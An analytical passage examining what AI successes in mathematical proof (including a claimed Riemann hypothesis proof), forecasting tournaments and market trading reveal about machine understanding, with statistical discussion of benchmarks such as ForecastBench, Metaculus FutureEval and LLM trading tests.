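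The four-color theorem, proved in 1976, shows how long it can take people to understand a computer-assisted proof. Appel and Haken reduced all possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them. In 1997 another team reduced the number to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier formalized the theorem in a proof assistant. By then mathematicians had far better reasons to believe the theorem than in 1976, but they still had no proof that a person could check by hand.

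People may learn more from the Riemann proof than from the four-color proof. The computer's part of the four-color proof was a long series of similar checks, and there may be no short reason why they all succeed. Tao's first impression of the Riemann proof is that it uses the full power of modern theories connecting number theory, geometry and symmetry. If so, people who already know those theories have somewhere to start. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics. He thinks anyone who shares that goal has much to look forward to, but that this is the wrong time to seek personal glory.

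### What the proofs show about the machines

All of this concerns what people understand. De Toffoli and Duede point out that in the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. This is the first premise of the argument from performance, applied to proofs. Machines can now produce proofs without conveying those ideas to people, but that does not show that the machines failed to grasp them.

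Several ways an AI system could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without understanding are easy to rule out. There was no existing proof to recall or copy. Luck does not produce an argument that passes a kernel's check of every step. Exhaustive search cannot work either, because there are infinitely many zeros, of which computers had already confirmed that the first ten trillion lie where Riemann said, and far too many possible Lean proofs to try them all.

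A more realistic worry is that a system could find proofs with very little insight by using the checker to guide its search. Lean gives only limited help with this, because it rejects only invalid steps. Most valid steps lead nowhere useful, and Lean accepts those too. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, with ten options for each. Blind search would face 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but 10,000 attempts would be enough if Lean rejected every bad choice immediately. Since it doesn't, a system still needs some way to judge which steps bring the goal closer, and Avigad counts that judgment as part of understanding a proof.

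Claude tries many ideas. In August 2026, before the full proof, it obtained a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function. All 650 ideas from its first round had failed, and in the second round it coordinated about 60 subordinate agents. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended byproduct of a request to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check its findings. Human mathematicians also discard most of what they try, and people don't take this as a sign that they don't understand the subject, though a success rate like Claude's would look poor in someone who had only a few ideas a year. The number of attempts matters less than whether later attempts build on earlier failures.

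Claude's share of the credit for the final proof is harder to settle. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because a brilliant mathematician guided it throughout. Nobody has tested this by having Claude work alone or with a weaker partner. Persiflage cannot tell how much of Alpöge's record reflects skill with AI and how much reflects access to better models and more computing power. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so constant guidance isn't always necessary, though none of those results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

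Marcus's point has less force for the later steps. Alpöge says he was out of his depth there, so he could not have supplied an understanding of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups. Either Claude had that understanding or the steps did not require it. People who share Avigad's view of understanding as a set of abilities will find it natural to say that Claude had it. Searle would say that the steps did not require it, however long the proof.

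People had also singled out the Riemann hypothesis before AI solved it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that for three decades this was the result people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Skeptics therefore have less reason than they had with earlier successes to suspect that the problem happened to suit machines and that people talk about it only because AI solved it.

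### New ideas, padding and counterexamples

One of OpenAI's October papers was on the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for many optimization problems even a fairly good approximate answer is hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward a proof for most of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her messages about the AI's proof to Aaronson, her husband. She found that the paper's citations were often irrelevant and that it was so badly written she could not read it without AI help. She also found that the proof rests on a completely new code, built by a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness".

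Her messages are evidence of originality, because a system that only recombined familiar tools probably would not produce a construction that an expert on the problem had never seen. They also weaken the hypothesis that AI systems cannot form new concepts, though one can always argue about what makes a concept new. The poor writing counts against the system on Hills's account, which requires an ability to explain. But when Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra to state the key properties of one part of the construction, it gave reasonable answers by combining claims from all over the paper, so someone who read only the paper would have underestimated what a model could explain.

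The Riemann proof raises a similar problem. Its original code is more than 200 times as long as it had to be, which looks like a failure of understanding if, as Wilkenfeld holds, understanding is tied to compression. But Alpöge was in a hurry and did not try to keep the code short, and Claude helped Sernau shorten it within days. A person who writes a rambling first draft and then a tight second one evidently understood more than the first draft showed. It is still unclear how much the shorter code simplifies the ideas, because programmers can also save many lines by deleting duplicates and letting Lean fill in routine steps.

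The Jacobian conjecture is at the opposite extreme. It concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches areas or volumes near each point. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original. In 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Confirming such a counterexample requires only calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

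A short answer like this is easy for people to check, but it contains almost no trace of how the system found it. The sum of fifth powers that refuted Euler's conjecture is just as easy to check, and it came from plain search. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), considers it highly unlikely that brute force could have found the Jacobian counterexample. His judgment about the size of the search is therefore better evidence about the system than the counterexample itself. The Riemann proof, by contrast, contains plenty of evidence about the reasoning, but nobody has read much of it yet.

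djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) tested the suspicion that AI's mathematical successes are mostly counterexamples. If they were, search would be a more plausible explanation for them. The paper ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results over the past decade, so AI depends on them no more than people do. The count does not show how anyone found the results, because a huge search may also produce a positive proof, and finding a counterexample may require a new theory.

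### When the explanation does not match the proof

If a system explains its own proof well, that is better evidence of understanding than the proof alone, as long as the explanation matches the proof. The Navier-Stokes equations predict how a fluid's speed changes, and OpenAI's result is that in rare cases they make the speed infinite at some point, which Scientific American notes cannot happen in nature. OpenAI published a written argument and a Lean proof of this result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not correspond, so the written argument does not explain the Lean proof.

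They also prove that translating ordinary mathematical language into a formal language, while always preserving its meaning, is harder than the halting problem. That is the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve it in every case, so no computer can translate every text perfectly. People can still check a particular translation, just as programmers can often tell that a particular program will stop.

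The theorem still stands, because the Lean proof establishes it independently of the paper. But the mismatch means that readers cannot learn from the paper why the Lean proof works, and that the paper is poor evidence that the system understood what it had proved. The model that added two numbers one way and then described the method taught in schools made the same kind of mistake on a small scale. Torres observes that the Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no written version that could differ from the code. That will change as guides appear, and each will need to be checked against the code.

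Testing Claude on altered cases would give better evidence of whether it understands the proof than asking it for another explanation. Alpöge expects his and Claude's method to work also for the extended Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. He could ask Claude to predict which steps will have to change and why, then let it make the changes without his help. If its predictions were right and the new proof passed the kernel, Claude would have shown several of the abilities that Hills lists, on a question whose answer nobody could have given it.

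## Forecasting: what matching the best human forecasters shows

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check a proof as soon as it exists, but nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, and a single correct forecast proves very little. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock started collecting predictions from political and economic experts and waited to see which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than guessing. Tetlock later identified a small group, called superforecasters, who did much better. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters.

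Questions about the future suit AI testing because the answers cannot be in a model's training data. Many earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from backtests, in which a model answers questions about events that have already happened. The outcome may be in the model's training data or turn up in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, rejects those claims as inconclusive for this reason. The results below come mainly from live questions.

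### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and similar sites. On a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens serves as a probability, so a price of 36 cents means 36%.

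The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one came from a company called Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference real.

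Harford reports that by October the superforecasters scored 68.9 on the ForecastBench index, the best AI system 68.8, and members of the public 62.8. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to everything scores 50. The best forecasters are much closer to 50 than to 100, though nobody knows how close to 100 a forecaster could get.

These results show parity with superforecasters. The systems' performance is superhuman compared with the general public's, and may be superhuman compared with superforecasters' on dataset questions, where 17 entries were ahead of them in July's provisional results. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill. Dataset questions reward looking up many figures and working out how often something has happened before, which language models do well. Market questions more often concern one-off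 events, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too, but its lead was small.

### A human score from 2024

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. Research on Tetlock's earlier tournaments found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also doubts that all the market questions require much judgment, since one was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

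The company has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but the institute accepts much of its criticism. The institute warns that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that the results may shift as more events are decided, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The extrapolation is needed because some questions are harder than others. On market questions, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated these figures in August. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have been decided, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, a difference of −0.017. For Cassi's system, the difference was −0.022 on later questions.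 This comparison is fair only if markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have since improved, perhaps because AI systems now trade in them, the adjustment understates what Cassi achieved.

Another objection is that the comparison favors the humans, because their score is the median forecast of 39 people. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it unfair to compare one model with a crowd. This objection applies less to Cassi, whose system combines forecasts from several models.

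The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and it appears to have published no results from them by early December.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs tournaments, now called FutureEval, that avoid the problem of old human scores. Ten professional forecasters and the AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions over the same months. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave 173 bots 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, because choosing them on the shared 99 would have favored bots that got lucky there. It then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

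On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. If b is 57% and p is 70%, the bots score about −20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the average scores for every tournament in which the two teams competed.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
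|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −0.26 if they gave the right answer 69.8% when the professionals gave it 70%. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which means two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in about 93.5% of such tournaments. That doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, the data were compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots.

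The best individual forecasters are still human. In summer, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in spring. Only the best bots come close to the professionals. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, so the result does not show that AI systems in general can forecast like professionals.

The Metaculus Cup is an open competition in which people and bots share one leaderboard. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he compares these results to exhibition matches and does not think they prove that AI has caught up.

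A high rank in the Cup can also overstate a forecaster's skill. In spring, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%, but most entrants answered few of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, the bot was also 33rd, which put it in the bottom half.

### How many questions it takes

Tournaments this small can detect only large differences. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the difference between their Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√n. It counts as significant at the 95% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors away from zero. To show a gap of 0.01, the number of questions must be about

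n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860

Even the estimate of 860 questions is optimistic. If one forecaster really is better by 0.01, luck will make the measured gap smaller than that about half the time, so 860 questions give only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires nearly 1,800 questions. With 99 questions, the gap would have to be about 0.03 to give a 50% chance of detecting it.

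A gap of 0.01 is not trivial, since it is half the superforecasters' lead in October 2025 over GPT-4.5, then one of the best models on ForecastBench. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is about 0.005, and confirming it would take roughly 3,900 shared questions at the same standard deviation. The number needed may be higher because questions often depend on the same events, and ten questions about one war are weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than ten about different countries.

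### Copying the market

A system can score well without understanding by copying a market's odds. This is easy on ForecastBench, because each market question comes with the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Dominus used the benchmark's own scoring rule to measure how much forecasters improve on the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 forecasters will seem to beat the market by luck. The test slightly favored the market, since it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price that forecasters saw.

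Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market only without the correction. Dominus argues that testing these two without a correction is fair because other people had singled them out weeks before the analysis. He also notes that chance alone would produce about two such results on average.

The superforecasters saw the prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the price gave the AI systems no unfair advantage over the people, but it did make everyone's scores harder to interpret. Dominus's figures for market questions show how much of a score the price can account for:

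| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% every time | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models were almost useless without the price, and with it they did worse than if they had just copied it. But these models could not search for news, so their results are weak evidence of what Cassi's system could do without a price.

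A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying either. Two people who both know a subject well will often agree, and Dominus warns that his figures measure only how similar forecasts are to prices, not where the forecasts came from. Cases where a forecaster departs from the price and turns out to be right are better evidence of independent knowledge. Suppose the price is 36% but the true chance is 50%. Copying the price has an expected Brier score of 0.27, and answering 50% has one of 0.25. Cassi's average gain over the market, 0.022, is about what a forecaster would gain by correcting an error of this size on every question. If the gain is real, it is hard to explain by copying. A system with such an advantage could also make money by betting, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that founders of AI forecasting companies say their systems do.

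The Financial Times tested an AI system on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system matched the market but did not beat it, and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a 100% chance to a cut that the market put in the low 90s. Their Brier score was better than the market's by less than 0.01, and a forecaster who is always too confident would have gained just as much.

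The Kickstarter experiment by Csaszar and colleagues is evidence that models can forecast without anything to copy. The models and the people read summaries of about 500 words that left out each project's name, the money it had raised so far and its backers' comments. Given two projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the one that would raise more 79% of the time. The best of the three investors was right 67% of the time, and the managers' combined ranking was right 56% of the time.

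Gemini's lead over the managers is statistically clear, but its lead over the best investor is less certain, with a p-value of 0.063. The results also varied in ways that are hard to explain by general ability. Claude models did worse than most other models despite high scores on standard tests, and the smallest version of Google's Gemma did better than the largest. Gemini clearly extracted something from the descriptions that most of the managers missed, which may have been a grasp of what customers want or just patterns in the descriptions of successful projects.

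### How the best systems work

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news about each and discards old or irrelevant articles. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and settles on a final probability. The bots that do best on Metaculus work similarly. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that building a good program of this kind around a model improves its forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

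Some of the improvements require no knowledge of the subject. Many bots are systematically too confident or too cautious. Their designers can correct this with a formula, fitted to past forecasts, that moves every new probability toward or away from 50%, whatever the question is about. On yes-or-no questions, this improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016, more than three times Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions. Many designers also set a maximum and a minimum probability. On Metaculus, giving 1% to an event that happens scores 230 points lower than giving 10%, so one confident mistake can cancel the gains from dozens of good forecasts.

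Good human forecasters use statistical methods too. They start from base rates (how often similar events happened in the past) and average their opinions. If these techniques account for much of a bot's score, they probably account for much of a superforecaster's. In that case, a high score is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, for both people and machines.

De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, used to think that AI would struggle because it lacks the feel for events that people get from living through them. He now thinks this kind of judgment matters less, because people often use it as a substitute for analysis that would take too long. He says that an AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travel plans for another. On this account,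 much of AI's advantage comes from not having human limits on time and attention. But a bot that reads foreign election results also has to work out what they imply for the question, unlike a system that copies a price.

Human forecasters also use AI. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on the 2023 model GPT-4 Turbo improved their accuracy by about a quarter. A tournament between bots and today's professionals may therefore compare AI working alone with people who have AI help.

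### What would happen if

A forecaster who understands an election should be able to say what would change if it went the other way. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes several kinds of question that come closer to testing this, including conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander writes that the models seemed not to entirely understand the concept. Experts he spoke to think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but expect it to improve gradually. The institute is working on a new test.

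A system can often answer an ordinary question from a base rate or a market price, but few markets offer prices for conditional questions. We would therefore expect a system that relied on such aids to do worse on conditional questions, as the models in that study did. We would also expect this from a system that understood politics but misread an unfamiliar kind of question. The models in that study are also now old.

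Even a correct conditional forecast may not show that the forecaster understands causes. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. In a bad economy, the opposition wins 80% of the time, and the economy is still bad a year later 70% of the time. In a good economy, the opposition wins 30% of the time, and the economy turns bad 20% of the time. Suppose also that who wins has no effect on the economy. The chance of a bad economy a year later is still 56% if the opposition wins and 31% if it loses, because the opposition tends to win when the economy is already bad. A forecaster could give both figures correctly and still wrongly believe that the opposition harms the economy.

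The forecaster can avoid this mistake by treating the two starting points separately. When the economy starts out bad, the chance that it stays bad is 70% whoever wins. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this for many background conditions at once. Ten true-or-false conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but easy for a machine to handle. The method works only if the forecaster includes the conditions that matter, and choosing them already takes some understanding of the subject.

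Nobody can rerun an election to check a causal forecast. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, so they can measure what the change causes and compare it with an AI system's forecast. Accurate forecasts would show that the system grasped how things in the game depend on one another, which is what Grimm means by understanding. They would be weaker evidence that it understands real politics, where nobody has written down the rules. Alexander argues that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions may be similar in the game and in real politics, but this is a guess until someone has results.

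### Forecasts that fit together

Researchers can test some aspects of a forecaster without waiting to see what happens. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Daniel Paleka and colleagues proposed asking a model several logically related questions and checking whether the answers agree. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues used the profit available from such trades to measure inconsistency, and found that models with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores.

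Consistency checks also apply to conditional questions. The probability that the Democrats win and the market crashes must equal the probability that they win multiplied by the probability of a crash if they do. A model is inconsistent if it gives 30% for both events happening, 50% for a Democratic win and 20% for a crash if they win, because 50% of 20% is 10%. If understanding means seeing how pieces of information are related, as Kvanvig holds, then such errors are evidence against the model's understanding. De Neufville says that AI forecasters still sometimes apply probability incorrectly, though people do too.

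Passing the consistency checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster who gives 50% to every event and to its opposite is consistent on those pairs without knowing anything about them. A system that copied prices from well-run markets would also be fairly consistent, because traders have already removed most of the contradictions.

### Forecasting science

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. When the models had to choose which of four methods would lead to an advance, the best model, GPT-5.4, was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they had to say whether an advance would happen by a given date, all six scored between 45% and 53%, below the 57% they would have scored by always answering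 "no".

In one example, GPT-5.4 had to predict whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a type of compound strengthens pain relief from opioids in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. It answered no because such a specific finding seemed unlikely, but researchers did show this. When the question was changed to ask whether they would show that the compound does not strengthen pain relief, the model answered yes, which was also wrong.

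On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 did no better on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about, than on later ones. A test of foresight should be much easier for a model that may already have seen the answers, so these questions probably also measure something else, such as memory for the exact details of a paper. Wu and colleagues found that people scored 73% on a sample of the questions, but they compared people only with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The sample covered only advances in AI, and some participants may have partly remembered the results despite instructions to skip any they recognized.

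The two kinds of question also test understanding differently. A pharmacologist may know exactly how opioids act on the brain and still be unable to say whether a particular experiment will succeed before December. Choosing the right method is closer to the understanding Grimm and Hills describe, and GPT-5.4 was fairly good at it. On this evidence, a model can have some grasp of a science and still forecast its progress badly, just as a bot can forecast well with the help of prices and base rates.

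All six models also tended to expect advances later than they came. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems that year. Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, appeared in November. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. A system can match the best human forecasters and make the same errors they do, and comparing the two will not reveal those errors.

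## Trading in several markets: what profits show

A program can follow stocks in New York, currencies in London and election bets online all day, which is more than any person can pay attention to at once. Alexander points out that a person may need several hours to find mispriced bets and several more to decide how much to stake, while AI systems can bet on hundreds of prediction markets every week. Trading in many markets therefore looks like a natural sign of superhuman ability.

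But profit is weaker evidence than a proof or a set of forecasts, partly because it depends on how well rivals trade. A proof stays valid however many other people can prove the theorem. A trader has to do better than other traders to earn more than the market's average return, so if everyone used the same system, however good, nobody would beat the average. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits there and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. The same program would earn much less the second time, even with the same knowledge of the world.

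### Speed and risk

Computers beat people at some kinds of trading long before language models existed. Suppose a share costs $50.00 on one exchange and $50.02 on another. A program that buys on the first and sells on the second within a thousandth of a second, faster than any person could react, earns two cents a share before fees. The program only compares two prices, so it needs no information about the company. The profit disappears if a rival's program becomes slightly faster.

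*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) contrasts older algorithms, which carried out people's decisions, with newer ones that make the decisions themselves. The newest are agents built on language models, which read prices and news, reason about them in words and place orders. They are much slower than the older programs and cannot win by reacting faster, so lasting profits would be better evidence that they understood something.

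Traders can also earn steady profits by taking a risk that rarely materializes. A strategy that gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 99% in the other earns nothing on average, since 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 99% = 0. But it has a 62% chance of going four years without a loss. Its returns would not vary during that time, so its Sharpe ratio would look excellent.

### How long a record has to be

The Sharpe ratio also shows how long it takes to tell skill from luck. Suppose a strategy's return above the risk-free rate averages μ a year, with a standard deviation of σ. After T years, the measured average has a standard error of σ/√T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-value:

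t = μ / (σ/√T) = S√T

Here S is the Sharpe ratio, μ/σ. The usual threshold for significance is a t-value of about 2. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 takes four years to reach it, and one with a ratio of 0.5 takes sixteen. A year has about 252 trading days, so a strategy would need a ratio of 2/√(50/252), or about 4.5, to reach the threshold in a 50-day trial, and few funds sustain even half of that.

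*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found margins of error about as large as this formula predicts. For records of about a year, the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 points wide, so an agent with a measured ratio of 1 could have a true ratio anywhere between about −1 and 3.

Spreading money over independent markets raises the Sharpe ratio, which shortens the time t takes to reach 2. Doubling the ratio from 0.5 to 1 cuts that time from sixteen years to four. Prediction markets can provide evidence even faster. Suppose a system pays 50 cents each for bets that have a 55% chance of paying $1. It gains 5 cents a bet on average, with a standard deviation of about 50 cents, so t reaches 2 after about 400 bets. A system that places hundreds of unrelated bets a week could build a convincing record within a month.

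### Live tests of language-model agents

In a live test, agents trade at current prices, usually with simulated money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 language models the same tools and let them trade 15 US stocks and ten contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. The test ran for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. All 21 models made money on stocks, but 17 lost money on Polymarket, and four of those lost more than half their stake.

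The best model on stocks, GPT-4.1, gained 6.25% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Over 50 days, that ratio gives a t-value of only about 1.2. The same model lost 34% on Polymarket. Across all the models, the correlation between Sharpe ratios in the two markets was close to zero, as we would expect if luck or habits suited to one market explained most of the differences between models.

Yu and colleagues also recalculated the results as if each decision had taken effect several days late. Returns on Polymarket fell by about two percentage points, while a two-day delay did not lower returns on stocks. The models seemed to respond to fresh information on Polymarket, even though most of them lost money there.

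*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which ran for two months in 2025. It combined four agent programs with five language models and had them trade Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum. The paper concludes that the agents consistently outperform buying and holding, but it reports that holding Tesla returned 46.9%, more than any agent earned. The best agent returned 40.8%, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 compared with 6.00 for holding. Buying Tesla on the first day and holding it would have given a t-value of about 2.4, so a trading record can be statistically significant without any skill.

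One of the four programs, HedgeFundAgent, got exactly the same results with all five language models, including a 29.15% loss on Tesla and a 39.66% gain on Ethereum. This suggests that the program itself determined the trades and that the choice of model hardly mattered.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Trader*, tested six models in three markets and compared each with a market index. The stock tests lasted about five weeks and the cryptocurrency test two. These were the returns, in percent:

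| | US stocks | Chinese stocks | Cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 8.39 | −1.23 | −12.18 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.56 | 1.31 | −14.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.11 | 0.84 | −15.30 |
| GPT-5 | 1.56 | −3.53 | −16.41 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.39 | −3.86 | −16.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06 | −1.53 | −18.63 |
| Market index | 1.87 | 1.65 | −14.30 |

No model beat the index in all three markets. DeepSeek beat it in two, and its lead in cryptocurrencies came partly from keeping up to 41% of its money in cash while prices fell. Even beating all three would have proved little, because if each of six models has an even chance of beating each index, and the results are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one will beat all three.

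The University of Hong Kong ran a similar test of ten newer models, which traded mainly currencies. Each model started with $100,000 in April 2026 and traded for six weeks, according to HKU Business School's announcement, *Testing AI in the Real World*. Results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, but the announcement names Qwen as the most profitable model in one passage and Kimi in another. Over six weeks, a model would have needed a Sharpe ratio of almost 6 to reach a t-value of 2. HKU Business School warns against treating the results as a measure of long-term ability, and Jiang, Li and colleagues say in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* that the evaluation is continuing.

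### A fleet of agents and its human rivals

None of these four tests compares AI systems with human traders, so none could show superhuman trading even if it ran for years. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, do compare agents with other traders. They built a platform on which about 100 agents at a time traded cryptocurrency futures, mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August 2026, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a matched sample of retail traders on the same exchange.

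The agents made only 353 trades in those four days. If the trades were independent, the gap would be about 3.4 standard errors. But trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together, and Barton and colleagues estimate that ignoring this makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, too small to be significant. However, the fleet also did poorly over a longer period, losing $217,000 between June 8 and July 26, and its builders had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

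Small, arbitrary differences in timing also affected the results. In one pair of otherwise identical agents whose schedules differed by 15 minutes, one lost $88 and the other gained $21.

The agents' use of borrowed money is more informative about their understanding than their profits are. Traders who borrow to enlarge a bet can lose their whole stake if the price moves far enough against them. The agents stated how far that was before 45% of their purchases or short sales, but they bet just as much in those cases as in the others. Their typical bet was five times the money they put up in both calm and volatile markets, although borrowing that much is far more dangerous when prices swing widely. This looks like a failure to use knowledge they could state. But users chose a risk setting that strongly affected the borrowing, so the agents may partly have been following instructions.

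### What remains after subtracting the market

A fund that keeps half its money in stocks gains or loses about half as much as the market, whoever runs it. To separate such effects from skill, Wang estimated how strongly each agent's returns followed the whole market, small companies, growth stocks and stocks that had recently done well. Subtracting these effects leaves what investors call alpha, the part of the return that skill at picking stocks could explain.

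Wang had six models trade shares in 56 large US companies in three replayed periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in random companies from the same sectors. In the 2026 period, a simple trend-following rule earned 19.0% and an S&P 500 index fund earned 12.1%, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

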